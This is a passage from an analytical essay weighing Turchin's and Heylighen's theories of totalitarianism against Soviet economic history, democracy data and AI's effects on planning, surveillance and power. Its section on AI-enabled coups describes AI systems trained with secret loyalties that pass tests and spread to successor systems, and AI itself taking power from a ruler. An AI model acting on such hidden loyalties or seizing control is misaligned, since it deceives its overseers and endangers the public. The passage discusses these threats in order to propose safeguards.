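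This overstates the case, because the static regime Turchin described depended on feedback about disobedience. The Soviet government received clear information about disobedience, although its information about consumer goods such as shoes was poor. It also responded to consumers when it was frightened enough. After it raised food prices in June 1962, workers in Novocherkassk went on strike, and troops killed more than twenty people. For almost three decades afterwards, the government kept state meat prices nearly unchanged, although this caused shortages.

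Heylighen's other argument rests on the law of requisite variety, which the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby published in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under this law, a controller needs enough different responses to match the disturbances it has to counter.

A room might warm up by any whole number of degrees from 1 to 12, which gives 12 possible disturbances. Its cooling system has four settings, which lower the temperature by 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees. By using a different setting for each, the system can leave the room 1 degree above normal after any of the four smallest disturbances. In the same way, it can leave the room 5 degrees above normal after any of the next four and 9 degrees above after any of the last four, which reduces the 12 disturbances to three outcomes.

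No choice of settings can reduce the number of outcomes below three. With any one setting, different disturbances produce different temperatures, so each setting can bring at most one disturbance to a given temperature, and four settings can bring at most four. Twelve disturbances therefore produce at least three temperatures. In logarithms, the controller cannot remove log₂ 12 − log₂ 4 = log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of variety. It would need 12 settings to hold the room at one temperature.

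Heylighen concludes that a society should let its members make their own decisions and use as many different strategies as possible, because this gives it more ways to respond to whatever happens. He points out that even an ant colony finds food more efficiently if some ants regularly leave the trail.

But Ashby's law does not specify where the responses should come from. A central office with 12 good plans would satisfy it as well as 12 independent firms would. The variety also has to be useful. A hundred settings on a cooling system don't help if they all heat the room. And a dictator who wants obedience could see his citizens as the source of disturbances, and use censorship and closed borders to make them more alike so that he can manage with fewer responses. The law therefore supports freedom only if the purpose of control is to help the society deal with the world rather than to make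 its citizens obey.

### Selfish rulers or willing followers

Heylighen and Turchin also disagreed about what causes totalitarianism. Turchin blamed individualism and the protest it provoked, while Heylighen blamed rulers who want to keep their power and privileges and who stop others from questioning them. Heylighen saw little that was modern in this, apart from better methods of propaganda and control, and compared totalitarian states with ancient kingdoms and empires.

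Turchin's explanation fits the late Soviet Union, where senior officials had special shops and country houses to protect. It fits Hitler's Germany less well. Rulers who cared only about their own survival would probably have used their trains for the war, but between May and July 1944, while Germany was losing, German and Hungarian officials deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary by train, most of them to Auschwitz.

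Selfishness is also too common to explain why some countries became totalitarian and others did not. Heylighen adds that power structures strengthen selfishness, and these structures probably account for most of the difference. The modern methods he treats as a detail also matter, because an ancient emperor could tax a distant village but could hardly supervise what its children learned.

If Heylighen was right, a country mainly needs ways to remove its rulers, and its people do not have to share a supreme goal. But people who get rid of one dictator may still want to belong to something larger, if Turchin was right, and the next dictator can exploit that. Both explanations could be correct for different periods, since believers may bring a movement to power and careerists may then keep it there.

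### Soviet growth as a test

The Soviet Union lasted 69 years, long enough to test whether forced integration leads to stagnation. Zhuravskaya, Guriev and Markevich (2024) report in *New Russian Economic History* that output per person grew by 3.4 per cent a year in the 1950s but only 0.7 per cent in the 1980s. The country kept pace with the United States until the early 1970s, without catching up, and then fell behind.

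To find out how unusual this was, Easterly and Fischer (1995) compared the Soviet Union with other countries in *The Soviet Economic Decline*. Their analysis had three steps, which Saul (2017) lists in a seminar presentation. They first used a regression across countries to predict growth from investment and education. Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 fell further below the prediction than any other country's, and the gap widened over time. They then tested military spending and found some evidence that it had contributed, but they describe the effect as modest.

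In the last step, Easterly and Fischer fitted a production function, an equation that relates output to capital (machines and buildings) and labour. The Soviet state relied on "extensive" growth, which means it mostly added capital and labour without using them much better. Japan and South Korea had relied on capital just as heavily, but Easterly and Fischer concluded that capital was a worse substitute for labour in the Soviet Union. They measured this by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is low when an extra machine is of little use without an extra worker.

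A common form of the function is *Y* = [*aK*^*r* + (1 − *a*)*L*^*r*]^(1/*r*), where *Y* is output, *K* capital, *L* labour and *r* = (σ − 1)/σ. The following illustration uses *a* = 1/3 and made-up elasticities, and keeps the number of workers constant:

| Change in capital | Extra output if σ = 1 | Extra output if σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 26% | 18% |
| Second doubling | 26% | 7% |
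| Third doubling | 26% | 3% |

When the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is low, a country can keep building factories and gain almost no output. The Soviet investment rate more than doubled between 1950 and 1987 while growth declined.

Easterly and Fischer found that total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain, had grown at a roughly constant rate. This is awkward for Turchin because, if that rate reflects new ideas, Soviet people kept having them as fast as before and economic growth slowed for another reason.

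But Beare (2008), in *The Soviet Economic Decline Revisited*, found an error in the calculation, and correcting it changed the results substantially. According to Simon's summary in *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition*, Beare found evidence that technical progress had been slowing, and thought the data too poor to reveal much about the elasticity. Easterly and Fischer (2008), in *Reply to Brendan Beare*, accepted the criticism but said a modified model still showed a low elasticity. The correction makes the evidence more favourable to Turchin but doesn't settle the matter.

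In *Life Cycle of the Centrally Planned Economy*, the economist Vladimir Popov also finds a decline. He estimates that total factor productivity grew by 0.6 per cent a year in the 1930s and 2.8 per cent in the 1950s, but was falling by the 1980s. Slow growth in the 1930s fits the idea that terror suppresses creativity, but productivity did even worse in the 1980s, when the state was far less brutal. Turchin could answer that the damage takes decades to appear. In any case, total factor productivity is a poor measure of creativity, because bad harvests and idle machines reduce it too.

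### Bombs and rockets

The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, launched the first artificial satellite in 1957 and put the first person into space in 1961. The bomb's design closely followed American plans that spies had obtained, but Soviet scientists had no such plans to copy for the satellite. Sergei Korolev, who led the rocket programme, had been a prisoner in the Kolyma camps under Stalin. The state had nearly killed him, yet he still did this work for it, so it had evidently not destroyed its supply of new ideas.

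However, the way these programmes worked partly supports Turchin. Several design bureaus proposed competing rockets and missiles, so the state allowed variety where it badly wanted results. Engineers also got feedback that no censor could suppress, because faulty rockets exploded. But competition did not always help. Rival bureaus divided the money for the Moon programme, and its giant N1 rocket failed on all four flights.

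Soviet engineers had designed original computers, including the BESM-6 of the 1960s, but at the end of that decade the government decided to base its main series on the American IBM System/360. The decision made much foreign software available, but it committed many talented people to copying. Soviet institutions could concentrate creative people on a few goals that the leaders understood, but they were worse at supporting ideas whose value the leaders had not yet recognized. Turchin's theory is mostly about such ideas.

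### Why the state collapsed

A state can survive a slow economy, and Soviet output per person was still rising a little in the 1980s. The historian Stephen Kotkin argued in *Armageddon Averted* (2001) that the country was lethargic but stable in 1985, and could have continued for quite some time if Mikhail Gorbachev had not tried to reform it.

Other explanations focus on what happened next. In *Collapse of an Empire* (2007), Yegor Gaidar, who directed Russia's economic reforms in 1992, emphasized the 1985–86 fall in oil prices, because the state needed oil money to buy grain abroad. The political scientist Mark Beissinger showed in *Nationalist Mobilization and the Collapse of the Soviet State* (2002) how protests in one republic encouraged protests in others. In *Stealing the State* (1998), Steven Solnick compared the collapse to a bank run. Once officials saw that their superiors could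 no longer punish them, they rushed to take the assets they managed before someone else did.

Solnick's account fits Heylighen and Campbell's analysis of free riders, and Beissinger's fits Turchin's view of what happens when fear weakens. Stagnation probably contributed to the collapse. The Soviet Union depended heavily on oil because it made few other products that anyone abroad wanted, and its leaders would not have risked reform if the economy had been doing well. But stagnation was one cause among several, and the collapse alone does not prove that the Soviet Union had reached an evolutionary dead end.

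The collapse is also weak evidence because Turchin's prediction had no date. The dissident Andrei Amalrik, by contrast, predicted in *Will the Soviet Union Survive Until 1984?* (1970) that a war with China would break up the country in the early 1980s. He was wrong about the war and several years early about the breakup, but readers could check his prediction.

North Korea has controlled its people even more strictly since 1948 and still exists, though it is very poor. China's Communist Party opened the economy to markets after 1978 but kept its political monopoly, and for the next three decades China grew faster than any other large economy. This suggests that a state can get a lot of growth from economic freedom without allowing political freedom, at least while it is catching up with richer countries.

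### Heylighen's forecast, 25 years later

In 2000 Heylighen expected the superorganism to bring more freedom, because he saw individualism, democracy and decentralization increasing. As society became more specialized, people would have more occupations to choose from. As organizations came to depend on one another, none could easily dominate the rest, so integration would mainly restrict would-be dictators.

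His description of the trends was accurate at the time. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman et al., 2026) compares each country's scores with those of ten years earlier, using expert judgments from the Varieties of Democracy project at the University of Gothenburg. In 2000, freedom of expression had improved in 52 countries and declined in five, while freedom of association had improved in 54 and declined in two. By 2025, both trends had reversed. Freedom of expression had improved in 11 countries and declined in 44, and freedom of association had improved in five and declined in 24.

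The extent of the reversal depends on whether one weights countries by population. The average country's democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, has fallen by 10 per cent from its 2012 peak and is back at its 1995 level. Weighted by population, the score has fallen by 30 per cent since 2003 and is back at its 1978 level. Nord and colleagues prefer the weighted measure because democracy is about people. They report that 74 per cent of the world's population lived in autocracies in 2025, compared with 50 per cent in 2005. India, which they now classify as an autocracy, has nearly 18 per cent of the world's people, so it accounts for most of that increase.

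The balance is much closer by number of countries, with 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. Twenty-one countries score so near the dividing line that the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. There were only 36 democracies fifty years ago, so Heylighen's forecast looks better over half a century than over the quarter-century after he made it.

Heylighen's forecast also covered freedoms that the index does not measure, such as the freedom to choose a job or move to another city. But it included democracy and freedom of expression, and so far he has been wrong about both. Over the same years most of humanity went online, so the world became more connected while political freedom declined. Turchin's view that integration and freedom can conflict fits this better than Heylighen's expectation that they would grow together.

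Academic and cultural expression, the measure closest to Turchin's idea of creative freedom, deteriorated in 41 countries over the ten years to 2025. Journalists and editors censored themselves more in 39 countries. Most autocracies are still not totalitarian, and 57 of the 92 are electoral autocracies, which hold elections that are not free and fair. According to Re: Russia, the political scientist Staffan Lindberg, who founded the institute that publishes the democracy report, notes that the present wave is much slower and usually less violent than those of the twentieth century.

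## 2008–2026: whether AI gives central rulers what the Soviet state lacked

Turchin died in 2010, before governments commonly used machine learning, and the scholars who now study AI and central power did not set out to test his theory. Applying his argument to AI is therefore an inference. It is worth making because he predicted stagnation and decay after watching a state that had poor information and, by today's standards, primitive technology.

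The Soviet state had three weaknesses that AI might remove. Its planners could not learn or calculate enough to run an economy well, its police could not watch everyone, and its leaders needed millions of people to carry out their orders. A dictatorship without these weaknesses might last much longer than the Soviet Union did and might not stagnate.

### The calculation problem

The economist Ludwig von Mises argued in 1920 that a state that owned all factories and land could not use them efficiently. Machines and raw materials would have no market prices if nobody traded them, so planners could not compare costs. For example, they could not tell whether a railway tunnel that takes more labour would be less wasteful than a detour that takes more steel. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board could set prices itself, raising them when goods ran short and lowering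 them when goods piled up.

Friedrich Hayek answered in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could gather the necessary facts. Millions of people each know a few of them, many of the facts change from day to day, and some of what people know is skill that nobody can put into words. For example, one person knows about a half-empty ship, and another knows about spare stock that could be used if supplies were interrupted.

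Planners therefore have difficulty with both arithmetic and facts, and computers have largely removed the difficulty with arithmetic. The economist Alec Nove, in *The Economics of Feasible Socialism* (1983), quoted an estimate that the Soviet economy made about 12 million different products. Balancing all of them in one plan would mean solving 12 million equations, each showing how much of one product goes into making the others. Solving *n* equations by the standard method takes about *n*³/3 multiplications, or roughly 6 × 10²⁰ here. The BESM-6, which managed about a million operations a second, would have needed some 18 million years. A present-day supercomputer that performs 10¹⁸ a second would need about ten minutes, and less in practice, because most products are not used to make most others.

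Some Soviet scientists hoped that computers would rescue planning. The Soviet press had denounced cybernetics as a "reactionary pseudoscience" in the early 1950s, but in 1961 a Party congress called it a major tool for creating a communist society. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, then spent two decades promoting a national computer network, later known by its Russian initials as OGAS. In his plan, some 20,000 local centres would send figures to about 200 regional ones, which would report to Moscow.

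The Politburo discussed the plan on 1 October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed it, and the leaders approved only smaller, separate systems. In *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), the historian Benjamin Peters blames the failure mainly on ministries that competed with one another and would not give up control of their own information. OGAS therefore never tested whether computers could make central planning work. It would have delivered reports faster, but a factory manager with a hidden reserve of steel would have had as much reason as before to leave it out of them.

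### How AI could favour central control

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that sufficiently powerful AI would reduce both difficulties, because it would turn local knowledge into data that a head office can copy and let the head office process far more of it. Their argument is partly a forecast, since it assumes AI that can do all the cognitive work people can do.

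A chain of cafés illustrates their model. Each manager learns what her neighbourhood likes, but no contract can specify in advance how hard she should work to learn it. If she owns the café, she can profit from this knowledge even after a quarrel with head office, so she puts more effort into acquiring it. As long as she cannot pass this knowledge on, the chain as a whole does better when she owns the café, which is Hayek's conclusion expressed in terms of property rights.

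The result can change once head office can own the knowledge too. Let λ be the factor by which joint direction of the cafés raises the value of a manager's extra effort, and α the share of that value she could obtain without head office. There are *N* similar managers, and head office can process information about only *K* of their cafés. Central ownership is then certain to do better if λ > (*N*/*K*)(1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)). It may also do better when the condition fails. For 100 cafés and α = 0.5, the condition gives:

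| Cafés that head office can process | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 15.1 |
| 50 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 1.5 |

A head office needs only modest gains from coordination to be sure of an advantage if it can follow all the cafés, but enormous gains if it can follow only ten.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's evidence comes mostly from older information technology. In the 1980s the head office of Mrs. Fields Cookies used software to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987. Across American retail, the four-firm concentration ratio, a measure of the largest companies' share of sales, rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent.

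However, these companies planned inside a market. They paid market prices for flour and trucks, and they lost customers to competitors when they planned badly. A state that owned every bakery would have neither source of information. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to the chapter, the economist Goldfarb has "quibbles" with the leap from a model of firms to conclusions about command economies. He also points out that knowledge can move away from the center. Much of a café chain's expertise in marketing and supply is at headquarters, and a manager who could get it from an AI system might leave and open her own café. This depends on whether many people have access to powerful AI or only a few.

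The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023), in a column that Khaleej Times reprinted, is less confident that markets will keep information dispersed. He accepts that Hayek was writing about knowledge that "cannot enter into statistics", which even a very powerful language model might be unable to use. But the large companies leading AI development are themselves in the business of centralizing information.

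Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also concede that local decisions may keep their advantage in periods of turbulence, innovation or uncertainty. Data about last year's sales can help a planner distribute existing goods, but they contain little about a product that nobody has invented. AI could therefore make a planned economy much more efficient without giving it what Turchin thought it would lack.

### What frightened people leave out of the data

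The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022) that AI may make autocrats' information worse. Democratic leaders learn from elections and a free press when a policy is failing. An autocrat who has suppressed both may hope to replace them with machine learning, but the data come from officials and citizens who are afraid of him, so the results are likely to confirm what he already believes. He then makes worse decisions, punishes people who complain about them, and gets even less reliable data.

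In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so true growth of 3 per cent would be reported as roughly 4. He compared reported growth with satellite measurements of how bright countries are at night. A ruler can similarly use satellites, electricity meters and payment records to check his own officials, and AI makes this easier.

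Opinions are harder to check. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 citizens support the government and 500 oppose it. Four in five supporters write about politics online, but only one in 25 opponents dares to, so there are 400 favourable writers and 20 critical ones. A system trained on their posts would estimate opposition at about 5 per cent instead of 50. The estimate would be the same for a million citizens in the same proportions. If fear then weakened a little and one opponent in five wrote, measured opposition would rise to 20 per cent without anyone changing their mind.

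The political scientist Eddie Yang tested a version of this problem in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. He found that AI was less accurate at identifying material to censor where there had already been more censorship and repression, because people had adapted what they wrote. More data of the same kind did not easily fix this, but data from freer societies helped. In the earlier *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (2021), Yang and Margaret Roberts compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with software trained on the Chinese Wikipedia. The two associated words such as "democracy" with quite different adjectives, which affected how programs built on them classified news headlines.

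So AI weakens the information limit unevenly. A modern planner with sales data could probably work out how many left shoes people need, but would still struggle to learn what people would say if they were not afraid.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

The police have an easier task than planners, because they can arrest a person without understanding what he wants. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied how Chinese authorities use facial recognition in policing. They combined records of unrest, government purchases and new software. According to ScienceBlog, the data covered 9,267 instances of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.

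Local police bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest, with the largest increase in the following quarter. They also bought more high-resolution cameras. A third factor, such as rapid local growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the economists also looked at unrest that the weather could explain, since weather affects whether people go out to protest. Purchases rose by a similar amount after that unrest.

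To find out whether the technology worked, Beraja and colleagues looked at later periods when the weather favoured protest, and found that such weather led to less unrest where the police had already accumulated more facial-recognition AI. AI that other public bodies had bought made no such difference, so the effect probably does not come from these places being richer or more modern. But the records of unrest come from a database built on news reports. If the cameras also discouraged people from reporting protests, the fall in unrest would look larger than it was.

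The second half of the study matters more for Turchin's argument. Beraja and colleagues identified each firm's first contract with police in an area where unrest had been above the median in the previous quarter. Two years later, these firms had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 48.6 per cent. Some of the additional software was for commercial customers, and the firms became three times as likely to begin exporting. Their output grew more than that of firms working for other government bodies in the same areas. Firms without contracts did not appear to suffer.

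This is evidence against the simple link Turchin draws between repression and stagnation. Officials who wanted to suppress protest gave firms money, and probably also data from government cameras that the firms could use to develop other products. The firms' improved software could then help the police suppress more protest. Beraja and colleagues compare this cycle to Soviet aerospace and to the chemical industry of imperial Germany, where undemocratic governments also supported research that strengthened their own position.

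The finding has limits. The economists describe the new products as generally small inventions, and they do not claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI. The study also measures what the engineers gained but not what the people under the cameras lost. A protester who stays at home might otherwise have started a newspaper or exposed a dangerous factory, and no software register would record that loss. Turchin can still argue that repression damages a society's creativity as a whole, but he can't assume that the damage will appear in the technologies the state pays for.

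### Barkov's managerial totalitarianism

Police are not the only people who can use such tools. The Moscow sociologist Barkov (2021), in *Uncertainty or Totalitarianism*, thinks that a new "managerial" totalitarianism is growing out of the wish to remove uncertainty from life. He contrasts it with the ideological kind that Turchin knew:

| | Ideological totalitarianism | Managerial totalitarianism |
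|---|---|---|
| Justification | Everyone must share the official values | Safety and predictability |
| What it controls | Political loyalties and world-view | Consumption and communication |
| Who controls | The state, through its security services | All parts of the state, companies and other organizations |
| Skill of the controllers | Often considerable | Often low, because software does the work |
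| Unobserved areas of life | Many | Fewer and fewer |

Barkov illustrates the last row with a sociologist's story about the Moscow metro in the 1970s. Late one evening, when he was unlikely to meet anyone official, the sociologist looked at what the other passengers were reading. One had something by Solzhenitsyn, another had typed pages by the satirist Vladimir Voinovich, and a young woman was leafing through papers from the Helsinki human rights group. The sociologist asked whether anyone could really call this totalitarianism. Barkov answers that control had many gaps because nobody had smartphones.

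The planned economy also left room for unofficial activity. Besides the personal favours that Ledeneva studied, there were underground workshops, private building crews and skilled fixers who found materials the plan had failed to deliver. If official enterprises depended on some of this activity, as Barkov argues, a state that used AI to stop all of it would have to get that work done some other way, and would depend even more on a good plan.

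New forms of control can also be less flexible. A traffic policeman might take pity on a man speeding to get a relative to hospital, but a camera cannot, and another camera may be watching the policeman. Barkov also notes that when nobody can break a rule, managers cannot tell whether people obey because they are honest, stupid or cowardly.

His article gives examples rather than measurements. The word "totalitarianism" fits them only loosely, because the managers he describes do not care what people believe, and a company that tracks purchases cannot send customers to a labour camp. But Turchin was concerned with whether people could still do things that nobody had prescribed. Constant monitoring can reduce this freedom without any ideology, because it leaves people fewer places to try something that might look foolish or suspicious.

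Barkov hopes that people will resist by paying in cash, using simpler telephones and demanding technology that keeps no records. He expects privacy to become a privilege for those who can pay, leaving everyone else under observation.

### People who have to obey

Even a ruler with complete information needs people to act on it. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to seize power from Gorbachev, but members of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, refused to storm the Russian parliament building. The attempt collapsed within three days.

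A made-up calculation shows why the number of participants matters. Suppose each person in a plot has a 1 per cent chance of refusing and exposing it, whatever the others do. The chance that nobody refuses and exposes the plot is about 1 in 23,000 with 1,000 participants and 82 per cent with 20.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could let a small group seize power without much human help. AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025) starts with how people stage coups without AI. Such coups need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and *AI-Enabled Coups* describes three ways AI could change this.

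The simplest is to replace people with machines that obey the head of an organization. A president whose soldiers and officials were AI systems would not have to worry about them refusing an illegal order, unless someone had built them to refuse. The same would be true of the head of an AI company whose staff were mostly machines.

Secret loyalties would be harder to notice. Someone with access to an AI system during its development could train it to serve him while behaving normally in tests. Governments and armies might then adopt it, believing it served them. If the system helped build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them.

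Finally, a few people might have sole access to the most capable systems for a while. They could use the equivalent of a huge staff of experts to plan a coup, break into computers or design weapons, and their opponents would have nothing comparable. This could help them take over an army, build their own forces, or gradually weaken courts and elections from within a legal government.

Their proposed safeguards aim to restore the check that human refusal provides. Developers should train AI systems not to assist with coups, let independent experts check them for secret loyalties, and protect them from tampering. They should also report what their systems can do and share access with several independent institutions. Governments should require these measures, buy military AI from more than one supplier, and make sure no single person can direct enough of it to take over.

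The people best placed to stage such a coup would also be responsible for many of the safeguards. A company head can weaken an internal rule, and a president can dismiss an inspector. Sharing access to AI helps because rivals have a reason to watch one another, but Goldfarb, who thinks AI may spread widely, warns that its spread could also make it easier to launch cyberattacks and obtain advanced weapons.

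The safeguards would do less for people who already live under a dictatorship. The dictator would not need a coup, and a system trained to obey the law would obey his laws. To protect anyone there, the system would have to refuse some legal orders, and people disagree about which ones.

AI might also stop following a ruler's instructions. A ruler who had replaced his generals with AI would then have few people left to help him, which might make it easier for the AI itself to take power. Prudent rulers may therefore keep some human subordinates.

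No group has yet carried out a coup of this kind, and the case for expecting one rests on what AI may become able to do. The nearest evidence on whether AI makes a state less dependent on people comes from China, where Beraja and colleagues found that police forces that had bought more facial-recognition AI later hired fewer staff and shifted towards more skilled desk jobs. This is a small reduction in the number of people a state needs, and the remaining staff can still refuse orders. Most people might also lose their influence gradually, without a coup, if governments and employers stopped needing their work.

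### How long such a regime could last

The economist Bryan Caplan asked in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) why totalitarian regimes had not lasted longer. War destroyed Hitler's regime, but the Soviet Union and Maoist China changed mainly because Stalin and Mao died and their successors were less willing to continue mass terror. Caplan also thought that freer and richer countries undermined totalitarian rule, because leaders and citizens could compare their own society with them.

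Caplan worried about technologies that would make succession less dangerous for a regime, such as drugs that let a leader live much longer or genetic tests that help officials select obedient citizens. He worried even more about world government. He estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would appear in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand. His estimate fell to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not decrease, and rose to 25 per cent if only one remained. Caplan acknowledged that these numbers were guesses, but they show how much importance he gave to outside rivals.

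AI could offer another solution to the problem of succession. Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that sufficiently advanced AI could preserve a set of goals for a very long time. Copies of the AI in different places could correct one another's errors, and they could enforce the goals after the founder's death. An AI system built to apply a founder's wishes might not reinterpret them when convenient, as Soviet officials could with Lenin's.

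This would require an AI system whose aims stay fixed, and nobody has shown that an AI system's aims can stay fixed for decades, let alone centuries. The founder's instructions would also have to cover events he never imagined. By Ashby's law, a regime needs varied responses to a varied world. An AI system might supply them, but a founder who wanted nothing to change might forbid many of them.

Outside rivals are harder to replace. The Soviet Union copied American computers, and Yang's results suggest that even censorship software benefits from data that freer societies produce. A dictatorship that ruled the whole world would have no free society to copy, so Turchin's prediction of stagnation would apply to it most strongly. But his further claim, that whatever stops developing eventually perishes, would lose much of its support, because a stagnant state is in danger when a neighbour overtakes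 it, and a world state has no neighbours. It might remain stagnant but secure until a natural disaster or internal conflict destroyed it.

The strongest evidence so far that AI helps central rulers comes from policing, where facial recognition has apparently reduced unrest in Chinese cities and slightly reduced the need for officers. Planners can now calculate far more than Glushkov could, but nobody has shown that AI can run a whole economy from the centre, and fear still distorts what rulers learn about public opinion. Rule without human cooperation and permanent rule are still forecasts. If AI continues to strengthen enforcement faster than it improves rulers' knowledge, the most immediate danger is a more efficient version of Turchin's static regime, in which rulers detect disobedience almost at once but still don't know what citizens think.

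## 2023–2026: what is left of the argument if machines can create

If machines can do the useful part of citizens' thinking, a ruler who does not know what citizens think may not need to. Turchin predicted that totalitarian states would run out of new ideas because he believed only free people produce them. His remarks on machines in the last chapter of *The Phenomenon of Science* show where this argument could fail.

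### The rising boundary of creative work

Turchin considered every creative act a metasystem transition, which sets up a new level of control and makes the work below it routine. Creative success therefore produces a great deal of uncreative work. For example, thousands of slaves had to build the pyramid that somebody else had thought of, and astronomers had thousands of sums to do on paper once they learnt how to predict the positions of the planets. Turchin wanted people to hand an activity to a machine as soon as they discovered a system in it, and move up to whatever was still creative. That would become routine in time too, so the boundary between creative and routine work is "steadily crawling upward".

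Turchin thought the main obstacle was language, because a machine could take over part of science only after scientists had completely formalized its language so that a machine could process it. His example from around 1970 was equipment that scanned photographs of particle tracks and picked out given patterns. He expected machines to later design experiments independently, though still following general recommendations about how to do science.

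Turchin assumed that people would always be above the boundary. His definition seems to guarantee this, because he lists "work by a computer" among the activities that happen within an existing system and so cannot be creative. But if a result counts as uncreative just because a machine produced it, no discovery could test the claim that machines cannot create. A fairer test is whether specialists find a machine's results new and worth using.

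### Machine mathematics and machine research

Mathematics is a good test case because no other science has a more formal language. In July 2024 two systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. People first had to translate the problems into the formal language, as Turchin would have expected.

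The Olympiad problems already had solutions, but an earlier system, FunSearch, found something new. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe it in *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models* (2023). A language model wrote short programs, another program scored them, and the model built on the best ones in further attempts. One task was to choose as many points as possible from an eight-dimensional grid without putting three in a line. The largest known set had 496 points, and FunSearch found one with 512. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring program.

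A formal proof shows only that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions. Mathematicians still have to decide whether the definitions express the intended concepts, whether the theorem is new and whether it leads to further mathematics.

Machines have also contributed to research on AI itself. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Google DeepMind reported that a later system of the same kind as FunSearch had found a faster way to carry out one step in training the company's Gemini models, which cut their training time by 1 per cent. The company was reporting on its own product, so there is good reason to want an independent check. The figure also doesn't measure originality, since a system could save a lot of time through routine engineering without coming near Turchin's boundary.

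This evidence makes it unsafe to assume that only people can produce new ideas, but it doesn't show that machines could replace human creativity in a whole culture. It is also strongest in mathematics, where the Soviet Union did well anyway because theorems don't threaten officials. A machine that blamed a shortage on official policy would be as unwelcome as an economist who did. However, a ruler can consult a machine in private, and it has no career to lose by giving an unwelcome answer.

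If machines can supply enough new ideas, a state can suppress its citizens and still develop, and Turchin's prediction of decay fails. The rulers also lose a selfish reason for restraint. In 1970 Turchin could tell the Soviet leaders that democratization would help their country, but a government with inventive machines could reply that it no longer needed that help. Anyone defending freedom against such a government would have to argue that freedom is valuable in itself.

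### Whether Turchin valued freedom for its own sake

Turchin wrote that totalitarian prohibitions fall on "precisely what constitutes the highest value of human existence". He thought the core of a personality lay in "unrepeatable, deeply individual creative acts", through which a mortal person can leave something behind. If a machine proves a theorem, it preserves nothing of the mathematician who might have proved it instead. This implies, though Turchin did not quite say so, that people would still have a reason to want creative freedom after society had stopped needing their results.

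His account of goals provides a stronger defence. Since science cannot establish what people should want, a machine that does science cannot establish it either. The machine could suggest a goal and argue for it persuasively, but Turchin distinguished conscious choice from "blind imitation of an example imposed upon us". He compared a person who gives up choosing to a healthy animal that gives up using its muscles. Nobody can exercise on another person's behalf, so on this view freedom is good for the person who uses it, whether or not anyone else benefits.

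But Turchin never separated this defence from his theory of evolution. If machines contributed more to evolution than people, his supreme goal could justify giving them the land and energy that people now use. He even considered that humans might be unsuitable material for further integration, and that "some other forms of life" would carry development on. He hoped this was false, but he gave no reason why it would be wrong to let people be replaced. His defence also does little for people who have no wish to create anything, whom he regarded with some contempt, although a right to freedom would have to protect them too.

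Even if machines are highly creative, one practical reason to preserve human abilities remains. Turchin advised people not to cut off any possibility irreversibly. A society that let human abilities decline while its machines worked well would have nothing to fall back on if the machines later failed, or became creative in ways nobody wanted.

### Institutions that stop needing people

Turchin argued, in effect, that rulers had to respect people because they needed them. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues apply similar reasoning to work, taxes and military service as well as to ideas, and ask what would happen if AI made people unnecessary for all of these. Unlike an AI-enabled coup, the process they describe doesn't require anyone to seize power.

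They argue that people keep institutions roughly on their side both deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting companies, and just by being indispensable. Labour receives about 60 per cent of American GDP and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP, so most companies have to please people who earn wages. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to listen to them less. Even ideologies have needed living followers, so those that destroyed their believers usually died out too.

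Kulveit and colleagues describe how this dependence could disappear:

1. Companies that hand work and decisions to AI outcompete those that do not, so the others follow or fail.
2. People and employers expect further automation and invest less in human skills, which makes it more attractive to automate the remaining jobs.
3. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so companies have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.
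4. Governments collect more of their taxes from AI profits and need fewer officials and soldiers, so it costs them less to ignore citizens.
5. Companies use their profits to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.

Solving one problem can make another worse. If the state taxes AI companies and supports people who have lost their jobs, those people can still eat. But the state gains economic power over them, because they now depend on it for income and it no longer depends on their taxes.

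In the milder outcome, people may be richer than ever and produce more music and literature, while they decide less and less. In the worse one, they cannot afford land or energy because machines use both more profitably. The milder outcome is a difficult case for Turchin because nobody has to forbid people to create, so they would keep creative freedom in his sense. He assumed that free creative acts would shape society and did not consider a society that leaves people free because nothing they do affects it.

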